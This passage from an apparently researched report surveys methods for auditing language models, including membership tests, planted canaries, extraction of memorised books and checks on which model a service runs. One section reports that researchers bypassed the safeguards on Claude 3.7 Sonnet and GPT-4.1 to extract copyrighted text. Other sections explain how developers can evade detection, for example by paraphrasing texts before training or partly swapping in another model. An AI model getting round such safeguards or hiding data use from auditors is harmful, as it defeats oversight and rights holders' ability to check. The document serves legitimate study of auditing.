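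The guarantees assume exchangeability, which roughly means that swapping the target documents that are not members with the held-out documents would make no statistical difference. Niu and colleagues prove that if a departure from exchangeability changes the probability of any event by at most δ, the error rates rise by at most δ. But an auditor of a closed model cannot directly measure δ. In the medical experiment, giving the held-out set more long answers pushed the false discovery rate above its 10% limit when a tenth of the records were members. The auditor also needs the model's probabilities and some documents whose membership status is known, which the researchers suggest requesting from the developer.

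### Why the false positive rate may be unknowable

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that no such test can prove the use of an arbitrary text in a commercial model. A convincing accusation needs a low false positive rate, which they define for one particular text x:

false positive rate = the probability that the test accuses a model trained without x

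To measure it, a tester would have to train the same model many times on the same corpus without x. She does not know the corpus or the full training procedure, and could not pay for the training if she did. She has only one finished model, and running the test on other texts measures something different.

In an extreme case, a model trained without a certain poem might still, by chance, predict it well in half of all training runs, but never predict any other unseen poem well. A tester who tried 1,000 other unseen poems would find no false alarms and estimate a false positive rate of zero, even though the true rate for the first poem is 50%.

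One reply is to treat the text, instead of the model, as the random element. If someone picked the text at random from a group before training, and the model did not train on it, the text is no more likely than the rest of the group to get the highest score. Zhang and colleagues accept that this reasoning is sound, and Niu and colleagues' p-values depend on it. The dispute is over whether a real book or article ever resembles a random pick. Zhang and colleagues examine the usual ways of finding a comparison group and reject each of them:

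- **Texts from after the cutoff** differ in date, topic and style, as the studies of WikiMIA showed.
- **Texts from just before and just after the cutoff** are more alike. But a developer with a cutoff of February 2023 may have collected scientific papers a year earlier, in which case the supposed members are not members either. The method also cannot test older texts.
- **Unpublished drafts** are usually less polished than the final version, and publication itself changes the rest of the web.

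To illustrate the last point, they suppose that J. K. Rowling chose the name Harry Potter at random and could as easily have chosen Leo Osborne. Even if a developer removed every excerpt of the books from its corpus, the model would still assign a higher probability to the published text than to a version about Leo Osborne, because it was trained on reviews, fan pages and Wikipedia articles about Harry Potter. The test would therefore wrongly indicate that the novels were in the training data. To correct for this, the tester would have to rewrite the web as if Rowling had chosen the other name, then retrain the model.

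The problem is worst for well-known works, whose owners are also the most likely to sue. A technical report that nobody quoted has less influence on other pages, so a comparison with similar reports would be more convincing. Even then, the test may give false positives. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests often mistake items that closely resemble training data for training data. An accused developer could expose this weakness by running the auditor's test on such items. Rezaei and Liu conclude that the tests can show that a model memorised a group of similar items, but not which of them it trained on.

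### When a developer rewrites the text

False accusations are one problem, and another is that a developer can make its use of a text harder to detect. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (Ertan, Böge and colleagues, 2026) describes a dispute in which a prosecutor presents a membership test to a judge who cannot see the training data. The accused developer may have paraphrased the text before training on it.

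To see how paraphrasing affects membership tests, the researchers built a program that has a language model write three versions of each passage of prose, then keeps the one that best combines the original meaning with different wording. It leaves headings, citations and code unchanged. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on either the original texts or the paraphrases, then ran nine membership tests with the original texts. The tests found a signal in the models trained on the originals but did much worse on those trained on the paraphrases, even though the paraphrases were about as useful for training.

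These models were trained on their texts three times at a late stage, when membership tests usually work best. A text used only once in pre-training would probably be even harder to detect. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a developer did not use a work. It is debatable whether a test that misses a paraphrase has failed, since the exact text was not in the training data, but a novelist whose book a developer had paraphrased for training would probably not be satisfied with that answer.

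Ertan and colleagues conclude that membership tests alone are insufficient evidence in copyright disputes. Niu and colleagues are more optimistic and see a list of suspicious documents as statistical support and a source of leads. The two positions are compatible, because an investigator can act on a lead too weak to settle a case, for example by asking the developer for its records.

Developers could solve much of the comparison problem by holding back a random sample of their corpus before training. Those texts would differ from the training texts only by chance, although passages may still overlap. Meeus and colleagues note that this is feasible even for expensive models if developers plan it in advance, and the makers of Pythia and OLMo have published such samples. Outsiders cannot create one afterwards for a closed model, but a writer can introduce randomness by adding a random string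 to a text before publishing it. Zhang and colleagues show that the false positive rate can then be calculated by simple counting.

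## Planted marks and verbatim extraction

A publisher can create her own comparison texts before publishing her articles. She generates 1,000 random strings, picks one at random to add to the articles, and keeps the other 999 secret. Researchers call the published string a canary. When a new model comes out, she calculates the probability the model assigns to each of the 1,000 strings and checks where the canary ranks.

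### What the rank proves

Suppose the developer never trained on the canary. The model may still rate some strings as more probable than others, for example those with more vowels. But its ranking cannot depend on which string she drew, because nothing about the draw reached the model. The draw gave every string the same chance, so the canary is equally likely to be in any of the 1,000 places:

P(canary ranks r-th or higher | no training on it) = r / 1,000

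The p-value is 0.001 if the canary ranks first and 0.01 if it ranks tenth. A publisher who accuses a developer only when the canary is in the top 1% has a false positive rate of 1%. She can calculate the p-value without retraining the model or knowing anything about the corpus. Zhang and colleagues accept this test as proof, though they reject membership tests on ordinary texts.

The canary must not affect what other people publish, so Zhang and colleagues recommend random-looking text that probably only a crawler will read. The publisher should also be able to show that she fixed the list in advance, perhaps by depositing it with a notary. If she tests many models, she needs a stricter threshold. With a 1% threshold and 20 models that never saw the canary, she has about an 18% chance of making at least one false accusation.

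A high rank is evidence that the developer trained on text containing the canary. That text could be a copy of her article on another website, so the test does not show where the developer got it.

### How many copies a mark needs

Mapmakers used to add fictitious streets to their maps to catch copyists. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, tried the same idea on a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 3 trillion tokens. They used another model to generate nonsense passages, inserted each one into a different public-domain book up to 1,000 times, and included the books in the training data. They compared these traps with passages generated the same way but left out of the training data. The table shows the AUC of their best test, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

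| Length of trap | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

Even the best of these results is weak evidence for a single book. If the scores follow a bell curve, a trap with an AUC of 0.748 would score higher than 99% of unused strings only about 8% of the time. Inserting 1,000 copies of a 100-token trap would also ruin the book, because together they are slightly longer than the average book in the experiment. Traps worked better when a reference model assigned them lower probability, with an AUC of around 0.8.

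Marks are easier to hide on a website. Meeus and colleagues put a trap in an invisible part of a web page and confirmed that a standard crawler collected it.

In *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) spread strings of random characters over many documents. In small models, marking more than about 200 documents improved the test little, while longer strings kept improving it. The score averages over the string's tokens, so it varies less by chance when the string is long.

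They also found ready-made marks in the training data of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters. Programmers often post hashes, fixed-length codes that a program calculates from a file and that look random. The researchers compared the model's error on these hashes with its error on freshly generated strings. They could reliably detect hashes that occurred more than about 90 times. One 128-character hash that occurred only 12 times stood out by ten standard deviations.

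BLOOM has about 135 times as many parameters as the model with the traps and was trained on roughly an eighth as much text, which probably explains much of the difference. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, marks became weaker as the training data grew but remained strong if the model grew too. Publishers cannot know how many copies they will need, because the number depends on models that do not exist yet.

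### Deduplication and other ways to lose a mark

Developers usually remove duplicate documents before training, which does not affect a mark that appears in many different articles. Some also remove repeated passages within and across documents, which could delete nearly every copy of the mark. Meeus and colleagues expect most developers not to remove repeated passages, because doing so is expensive and can make the model worse at some tasks, but a publisher cannot rely on that.

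*The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) describes "fuzzy" traps, in which a publisher inserts a reference passage along with altered versions of it. Because the copies differ, a program that removes only exact duplicates leaves them in place. The publisher later tests the model on the reference passage.

Wei and colleagues also tried replacing ordinary letters with identical-looking characters from other alphabets. Readers cannot see the change, but the tokenizer splits the words differently. When several publishers used this method at once, their marks weakened each other, because the training data then contained most of the possible spellings of many words. A developer can also remove the marks by converting the characters back, and the altered text is harder for search engines to index.

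### Marks made of ordinary prose

*STAMP Your Content* (Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi, 2025) marks documents through word choice instead of a random string. A language model writes several versions of each document, each with a different secret key. At every token, the key selects part of the vocabulary and slightly raises the scores of the tokens in it, so the versions use different words for the same content. The publisher releases one version and keeps the others.

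To test a model, she calculates its perplexity on each published version and subtracts its average perplexity on the private versions of the same document. If the developer did not train on the published versions, these differences should average about zero. For n documents with an average difference of d̄ and a standard deviation of s, the test statistic is

t = d̄ / (s / √n)

A strongly negative t means that the model predicts the published wording better than chance would explain. The test adds up weak evidence from many documents, so none of them has to be repeated.

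Rastogi and colleagues reworded four sets of test questions, then further trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 6.7 billion tokens that included each set once. Each set made up less than 0.001% of the data. Their test for whether the model had trained on the questions gave p-values from 0.0007 down to 0.0000066. It gave no false positives on models that had not trained on them.

A full pre-training run would be a harder test. Olmo 3's training mix is almost 900 times as large as the one in this experiment, so the same questions would make up a far smaller share of it. The method also requires the publisher to release text that a machine has reworded. That may be acceptable for exam questions, but few novelists would agree to it.

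### Random strings that were already there

All these marks must be in the text before the developer collects it, so they can't help with text that is already published. In *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by using random-looking strings that people publish for other reasons, such as hashes, shortened web addresses and cryptocurrency wallet addresses. The rules for generating these strings are public, so an auditor can produce any number of new ones to serve as the unused strings.

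The researchers took 100 such identifiers from each collection they tested and generated 127 alternatives for each. They combined several membership scores to rank each real identifier among its alternatives. If the model had not trained on the collection, the 100 ranks should be spread evenly from 1 to 128.

They tested three Pythia models and one OLMo model, whose training data are public. The p-value was 0.0031 or lower for every collection the developers had used and between 0.066 and 0.96 for those they had not, so the test made no mistakes at a threshold of 0.01. Its accuracy depends on copying the format exactly, since alternatives with the wrong mix of capital and small letters produced false positives.

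The method suits code and technical forums better than novels or news, which rarely contain hashes. Some hashes also appear all over the web, such as the standard hash of an empty file, so an auditor should choose identifiers that occur only in the collection she is testing. Where no identifiers exist, she may be able to make some. Rossi and colleagues took a set of school mathematics problems, changed the numbers in each one consistently, and used the results as alternatives. After they trained a small model on 100 of the original problems, the p-value was 0.0000016.

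### The order of test questions

A set of test questions can contain a random choice that nobody planted. If its creators put the questions in a random order, any other order was equally likely. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) use this in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* to check whether a model was trained on the published file. They calculate the probability the model assigns to the whole file in its published order and in each of m random shuffles.

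As in Niu and colleagues' test of single documents, the p-value depends on the rank and cannot be below 1 / (m + 1) with m shuffles. Very strong evidence would therefore require a very large number of shuffles, so the researchers also developed a faster version. It divides the file into groups of neighbouring questions, compares each group's published order with the average of its shuffles, and tests whether the differences are above zero overall.

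The researchers trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 20.2 billion tokens, including ten sets of questions that each appeared between one and 100 times. The faster test clearly detected every set that appeared ten or more times, and sometimes detected one that appeared only twice. For one set, the p-value was about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. The basic test would have needed around 100 billion shuffles to reach that value. The researchers also examined four public models and found little evidence of widespread training on test questions.

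The test can give a false positive if the creators sorted the questions, for example by subject, because a model may find a sorted file easier to predict even if it has never seen it. Creators can prevent this by shuffling the questions once before release. The test can also miss contamination if a developer shuffles the questions or splits the file into single items, because the model then never learns the published order. Rastogi and colleagues add that the model must process large parts of the file together during training for the test to work. A positive result shows that the model was exposed to the file but doesn't measure how much the exposure raised its score.

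### Measuring how much text a model can reproduce

Unlike the methods so far, extraction can work from the generated text alone, without the model's probabilities. If a model writes out a long, distinctive passage from a book, and the product did not look it up on the web, the only plausible explanation is that the model memorised the passage in training.

The usual test takes 100 tokens from a text, gives the model the first 50 as a prompt, and checks whether its most likely continuation matches the other 50 exactly. This is verbatim extraction, and the answer is yes or no. Probabilistic extraction measures how likely the model is to produce the exact continuation when it samples:

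p = p(x₅₁ | x₁, …, x₅₀) × … × p(x₁₀₀ | x₁, …, x₉₉)

A researcher with access to the probabilities can calculate p without generating anything. As with pass@k, the chance of getting the passage at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.1%, 1,000 attempts give a 63% chance of success and 3,000 give 95%. One version of Llama reproduced a quotation from *The Great Gatsby* with p = 35%, so three attempts would have a 73% chance of producing it at least once.

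Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) applied this to 200 books and 14 models in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They moved through each book ten characters at a time and counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1%. This threshold is demanding because the model has to give each of the 50 tokens a probability of about 87% on average.

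They checked it on text the models could not have memorised. In a novel published after Llama 3.1 was trained, no passage except the copyright notice and popular quotations had a probability as high as one in a quadrillion.

Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books in its training data. Memorisation varied widely among the 200 books tested. The model had memorised nearly all of George Orwell's *1984* and about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, but hardly any of most others. The next table shows how much of *Harry Potter* and of Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim* lies in passages that the model reproduces with at least the stated probability.

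| Model | *Harry Potter*, p ≥ 1% | *Harry Potter*, p ≥ 50% | *Sandman Slim*, p ≥ 1% | *Sandman Slim*, p ≥ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

Size alone does not explain the differences between models. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 49.1% of *The Alchemist*, while Qwen 2.5 72B, which is about as large, had memorised 5.8%.

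These percentages describe separate 50-token pieces, each prompted with the text that precedes it in the book. Cooper and colleagues also generated the whole of *Harry Potter* from a prompt of a few words. They used beam search, which follows several likely continuations at once and keeps the most probable. The only other text they supplied was chapter headings, which they added where the model tended to stop. The result matched the original almost exactly, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1.

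### Books from commercial chatbots

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied, but the researchers first had to bypass the safeguards on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1.

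They counted only near-exact matches of at least 100 words, in the right order. As a check, they tried the method on a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training cutoffs, and it failed on every model. The table shows how much of each book they recovered.

| Book | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (safeguards bypassed) | GPT-4.1 (safeguards bypassed) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
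| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 95.8% | 4.0% | 76.8% | 70.3% |
| *1984* | 95.5% | 3.6% | 5.9% | 9.6% |
| *The Hobbit* | 70.2% | 2.0% | 5.2% | 7.2% |
| *Beloved* | 2.0% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0% |

The paper's detailed results give slightly lower figures for *Harry Potter*, such as 92.3% for Claude. Most of the other attempts on copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. The table does not rank the models by how much they memorised, because the researchers used different settings for each one.

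A small percentage can still be strong evidence. The 4% of *Harry Potter* extracted from GPT-4.1 amounts to about 3,200 words, and the longest single match from Gemini was 9,070 words. Such matches show that these passages were in the training data, but they do not prove that the developer had the whole book, since long excerpts also circulate separately. Cooper and colleagues found that Phi-4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books, could reproduce famous quotations from them. Whether memorised text in a model counts as an unlawful copy is a question for the courts.

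### Why a failed extraction proves little

All three models in the comparison of *Harry Potter* and *Sandman Slim* had trained on both books, but an investigator who judged by extraction alone would have concluded that none had trained on *Sandman Slim*. Developers can make extraction harder still by removing duplicates from the training data.

The result also depends on the prompt. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. Refusals in a commercial product can also hide memorised text. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter of *Harry Potter*, but Ahmed and colleagues recovered more text from it when they started again at each chapter.

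Requiring an exact match also misses near-verbatim extraction. Under top-k sampling, a passage has a probability of zero if any of its tokens is outside the k most likely. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) gives an example in which the exact passage had a probability of zero, but versions within five small edits of it had a combined probability of 86%.

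Ahmed and colleagues' method also failed on all four models for *The Duchess War*, a romance novel in Books3. It had failed in the same way for the novel published after the models' cutoffs, so the failure does not indicate whether any developer trained on *The Duchess War*.

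## Checking which model is answering

A publisher who gets a chatbot to reproduce a long passage from her book has evidence about the model that produced the passage, which may not be the model named on the chatbot's page. A provider can update a model without renaming it, send some requests to a different model, round the model's weights or edit the hidden system prompt. Faults in the software that runs a model can also change its answers.

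### How one name can cover different systems

Some providers disclose that they switch models. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers, separate AI systems that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation. If a classifier flags a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and the user gets a notice. According to *Behold Mythos!*, the classifiers also cover requests about building cutting-edge AI, and Fable 5 can be set to refuse flagged requests instead.

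Anthropic reported that more than 95% of sessions involved no switch, but switches were much more common for some users than for others. At launch, most requests about biology and chemistry went to Opus 4.8. A researcher who tested "Fable 5" on biology questions and ignored the notices would mostly have measured the older model.

Other changes are accidental. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. From 5 August, 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer prompts. A routine change to how the company spread traffic across its servers raised that share to 16% in the worst hour. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had far more trouble than others. The share of misdirected requests peaked at 0.18% for people using the model through Amazon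 and stayed below 0.0004% for those using it through Google.

A separate misconfiguration occasionally gave high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions. In the third fault, the model's weights were intact, but a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens during sampling sometimes dropped the most probable one.

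Anthropic's own tests missed these problems, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read. Anthropic says it never reduces quality because of demand or server load, but outsiders cannot verify this from the answers they receive.

### One set of weights, many hosts

Anyone with enough hardware can offer an open-weight model as a service, and the results vary widely. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, sent 4,000 requests to each of many hosts of its Kimi K2 model. It looked at tool calls, the structured messages with which a model asks another program to do something, such as run a search. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* gives results from November 2025, including these:

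| Host | Agreement with Moonshot's service on when to call a tool (F1 score) | Tool calls in the required format |
|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | at least 80% | 100% |
| Together | at least 80% | 72.0% |
| Groq | 69.5% | 100% |
| Nebius | 50.6% | 84.5% |

When Moonshot repeated the test on its own service, the results matched only about 84% of the time because sampling is random. The company therefore treats any score above 80% as acceptable.

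A host can score low even with the correct weights. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to run the published weights on vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models. Only 218 of more than 1,200 expected tool calls worked, mainly because the prompt lacked the final marker that tells the model to begin its reply, so the model continued the user's text instead. After this and other repairs, about 1,000 calls worked, but 24% of attempted calls still had errors, often because the model called tools that the request had not offered. Moonshot's service prevents this with software that blocks invalid tokens, which vLLM lacked. A host with the correct weights could thus have scored about as low as Together did for format.

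Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many of the odd user-reported test scores to wrong sampling settings. The company now publishes broader checks, including long mathematics problems that expose damage from rounding a model's weights. A full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each.

### Testing a service against reference weights

Moonshot's checks cover particular skills. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, ask a more general question: could the service's answers and the reference model's answers have come from the same probability distribution? Their test needs only text from the service and a trusted copy of the model:

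1. The auditor chooses some prompts, such as 25 unfinished passages from Wikipedia.
2. She collects about ten completions per prompt from the service, and as many from the published weights with the same sampling settings.
3. She compares completions of the same prompt in pairs, counting the positions where both have the same token. This count is the kernel, a function that scores how similar two items are.
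4. She calculates the test statistic, an estimate of the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

   average score within the reference set + average score within the service's set − 2 × average score between the sets

5. She shuffles all the completions into two new sets many times and recalculates the statistic. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a statistic at least as large as the original.

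Suppose the prompt is "Name a fruit" and the only answers are "a ripe apple" and "a ripe mango". Identical answers score 3 and different ones score 2. The reference model says apple three times and mango once, while the service says apple once and mango three times. The average score is 2.5 within each set and 2.375 between them, so the statistic is 2.5 + 2.5 − 4.75 = 0.25. There are 70 ways to divide the eight answers into two sets of four:

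| Apples in the first set | Number of ways | Statistic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 or 3 | 32 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 36 | −0.33 |

In 34 of the 70, the statistic is at least 0.25, so the p-value is 0.49 and the auditor has no evidence of a difference. With 20 answers from each source in the same proportions, the p-value would be 0.004.

Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves by rounding the weights or adding a watermark. With 250 completions from each model and a false positive rate of 5%, the test detected a typical alteration 77.4% of the time. It always detected a swap between model families, but detected a swap between the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 only 75% of the time.

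They then tested 31 services, from nine companies, that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024. Since an honest host may run a model at 16-bit or 32-bit precision, they flagged a service only if its output differed from both. They flagged 11, and no audit cost more than a dollar. Perplexity's services failed every test. The output of its Llama 3 8B was about as far from the reference as GPT-3.5 Turbo's was, but its answers were also unusually similar to one another, which different sampling settings could explain. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. The paper's code and data are public.

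An auditor of a closed model has no reference weights. She can compare today's answers with ones she saved earlier, which may reveal a change, but she cannot tell whether either set came from the advertised model.

### Partial substitution and honest differences

A dishonest provider can make substitution harder to detect by doing it only sometimes. If a fifth of the answers come from a cheaper model, the gap between the two distributions shrinks to a fifth, and the MMD, which measures the squared gap, shrinks to a twenty-fifth.

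*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested this by mixing answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with answers from a copy rounded to 8 bits. When 20% of the answers came from the rounded copy, the test flagged the mixture about as rarely as it would an honest service. For smaller models, it usually missed the rounding even when every answer came from the rounded copy, which is much worse than Gao and colleagues' median result. A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

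Cai and colleagues also trained classifiers to recognise a model by its style. Earlier work had distinguished different models this way with about 98% accuracy, but the classifiers did no better than guessing when comparing original and rounded versions of the same model. Ordinary benchmarks helped little, because the two versions usually had similar scores.

Honest providers can also fail a test. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that providers choose their own temperature, default system prompt and serving software, usually without documenting them. The audit in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) flagged a different model 78% of the time and a small change in temperature only 8% of the time, but it flagged the same model 61% of the time when only the reasoning effort had changed. A flag is therefore a reason to ask about settings before accusing a provider of substitution.

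Stronger evidence of substitution comes from unofficial resellers, which sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini in places where the developers do not. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 research papers. They tested 24 model offerings from three of the services by comparing their answers to specially written prompts with the answers of known models. Eleven offerings failed this identity check. On a test of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. The researchers treat a match with another model as evidence of substitution, not proof, and do not extend their findings to the other 14 services. Still, some published results may describe a different model from the one the paper names.

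Other researchers have made monitoring cheaper or adapted it to more restricted services. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues repeatedly request a single token with its log probabilities and compare the averages over time. They could detect a single step of further training at a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses only the first token of each answer, without probabilities. *AgentProv* (2026) compares how often an agent chooses each of its tools, and *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) uses the reasoning summaries that some products show.

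### Signatures in the probabilities

Output probabilities can identify a model much more precisely than text can. A model's narrow output layer confines its scores to a small subspace, and *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) uses that subspace as the model's signature.

In the earlier toy model of words after "The sky is", the score for "grey" is always the average of the scores for "blue", "clear" and "dark". The same is true of their log probabilities. Suppose two services both claim to run this model:

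| Service | blue | clear | dark | grey | Average of the first three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.88 | −0.88 | −3.88 | −1.88 | −1.88 |
| B | −0.92 | −0.92 | −2.30 | −2.30 | −1.38 |

Service A's output is consistent with the model, but no prompt could have made the model produce Service B's. The output of a real model with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000 has to satisfy about 96,000 equations like this one.

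An auditor without the weights can work out the subspace from a number of complete outputs roughly equal to the model's width. Commercial services return probabilities for only a few top tokens, if any, but some have let customers raise the scores of chosen tokens. The researchers could recover the whole distribution by pushing different tokens to the top. They estimated that mapping the subspace of a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost between about $400 and $2,700, depending on the method.

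Someone who knows the subspace can adjust another model's output to fit it. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, describe a signature that is harder to fake. Nearly all current models rescale the hidden vector to a fixed length just before the output layer. In the toy model, this would mean that h₁² + h₂² = 2, so the possible vectors form a circle, which the output layer stretches into an ellipse. The auditor can recover the vector from the probabilities:

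h₁ = (log p(blue) − log p(dark)) / 3, h₂ = (log p(clear) − log p(dark)) / 3

For service A, both are 1, so the output passes. A forger who used h = (2, 1) would satisfy the rule about averages but fail this check, because 2² + 1² = 5.

In tests on four open-weight models, the model that had produced an output was always the closest match, by several orders of magnitude. The researchers estimate that working out the ellipse of a 70-billion-parameter model from its outputs would cost over $16 million in queries and take thousands of years of computing with current methods. An auditor would therefore need to get the ellipse from the weights or the provider. They suggest that providers could deposit it with a trusted third party, who could help settle disputes over whether a provider's model produced a harmful output.

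Providers have reasons to withhold the probabilities, since outsiders can use them to copy the output layer, reconstruct hidden prompts or train an imitation. According to Cai and colleagues, several providers removed or restricted the option to adjust token scores after researchers showed how much it revealed.

A possible compromise is to publish only the order of the most likely tokens. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) shows that a long enough ranking identifies a model, and proves that constructing other weights with the same set of possible rankings is NP-hard. In the paper's test, distinguishing an Olmo 3 base model from its instruction-tuned version took the top 2,481 tokens. Complete rankings would let outsiders approximate the output layer, but the researchers found that a list can be long enough to identify the model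 but too short for this attack. No service in Cai and colleagues' 2025 survey returned probabilities for more than 20 tokens.

### Whether one model derives from another

A company might fine-tune someone else's open-weight model and sell it as its own. Exact signatures are little help in detecting this because small changes to the weights can alter them. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues updated a small model once, changing no weight by more than about 0.0001, and the model could no longer produce any of the complete rankings they tested.

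How badly a second model fails to reproduce a ranking is more informative than whether it fails. The researchers counted how many of the top tokens they had to include before the second model could no longer produce the same ranking. They needed the most tokens for a later version of the same model, fewer for a model of the same size trained on slightly different data, and the fewest for an untrained model.

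A model's text can also hint at which family it belongs to. Gao and colleagues used their statistic to compare text from 13 models and found that models from the same family usually wrote more alike than models of the same size. But two models can also write alike because they learned from similar data or from the same teacher model, so resemblance does not prove that one started from the other's weights.

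The comparison is more direct if the auditor has both sets of weights. Separate training runs normally start from different random weights, so the resulting models should not match position by position. Light fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly. A copier can hide the match by reordering the network's internal units without changing its answers, so the auditor also has to check for reordered copies.

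A developer can also make copies of its model easier to detect by training the model to give a distinctive answer to a secret phrase. If another company's model gives the same answer to that phrase, it probably derives from the original. The developer has to do this training before release, and later training may remove the answer.

### Hardware that attests to the served model

All these tests infer a model's identity from its behaviour. With hardware attestation, the processor provides evidence of what it is running. The provider loads the model into a trusted execution environment, a part of the hardware that the machine's owner cannot secretly alter. The hardware calculates a hash of the software and weights and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The user's program checks the signature and compares the hash with a published one, which will not match if even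 a single weight has changed.

Cai and colleagues measured how much the protection slowed an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on an Nvidia processor. With 64 simultaneous requests, the protected version produced about 3% fewer tokens per second and took 79 milliseconds to begin an answer instead of 68. With one request at a time, it produced 15% fewer tokens per second. Purely mathematical proofs of the computation would not require special hardware, but they take far more computing power. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image model.

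Attestation would detect partial substitution if every answer came with a valid signature, but users would still have to trust the manufacturer. They would also need a reference hash. For an open-weight model, anyone can calculate one from the published file. For a closed model, a matching hash shows only that the provider is running the version it registered. Proving how the model was trained, including on what data, is a separate problem. The hash also has to cover the software that adds the system prompt and selects the model, or the provider could change the prompt or switch models unnoticed. The main obstacle is that providers have to agree to offer attestation.

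### What an ordinary user can check

Asking a chatbot which model it is proves little. In Cai and colleagues' tests, models often named their family and developer correctly but gave reliable answers about their size or rounding less than 5% of the time. Other companies' models often claimed to be Llama when a system prompt told them they were.

Users can read notices about switched models and check the provider's status page, although both depend on the provider's honesty and may come late. In *Model output quality* (2025), its public log of the faults described above, Anthropic announced on 12 September that it had found the causes, more than five weeks after the first fault began. Someone choosing a host for an open-weight model can look for test results from the model's developer, such as those Moonshot publishes for Kimi. Where an interface offers dated versions of a model, choosing one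 reduces the risk of an unannounced update.

The most useful independent check is to save a few questions from one's own work and repeat them in new conversations with the same settings. Suppose a service answered a question correctly 18 times out of 20 last month and 9 out of 20 today. Chance alone would produce a gap that large, in either direction, about six times in 1,000. Someone who tracks 50 questions should expect an occasional false alarm and retest any question that shows a drop. If the developer also offers the model directly, asking the same questions there can show whether the problem is limited to one host.

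## Inspection by courts, regulators and auditors

A user who suspects that a chatbot has changed can do little more than ask it the same questions again. Courts and regulators can compel a company to open its files, and auditors can refuse to vouch for a company that denies them access. As far as the public record shows, only lawsuits have let outsiders search the training data of a leading closed model at length, and those outsiders are allowed to reveal little of what they saw.

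### Searching OpenAI's training data

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. Its case is now one of about a dozen combined before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. As Matulionyte explains in *AI, Copyright and Data Transparency*, a copyright holder must first prove that the developer used her work, which is hard when the training data are secret.

In February 2024, The New York Times asked OpenAI for documents showing which of its articles were in the training data. OpenAI offered to let the newspaper's experts search the data themselves. At a hearing that September, OpenAI's lawyers told the court that the company had no tools for searching the datasets efficiently. According to the newspaper's *Memorandum of Law in Support of News Plaintiffs’ Motion for Sanctions* (2026), the search took place in a single room in San Francisco, on laptops OpenAI provided.

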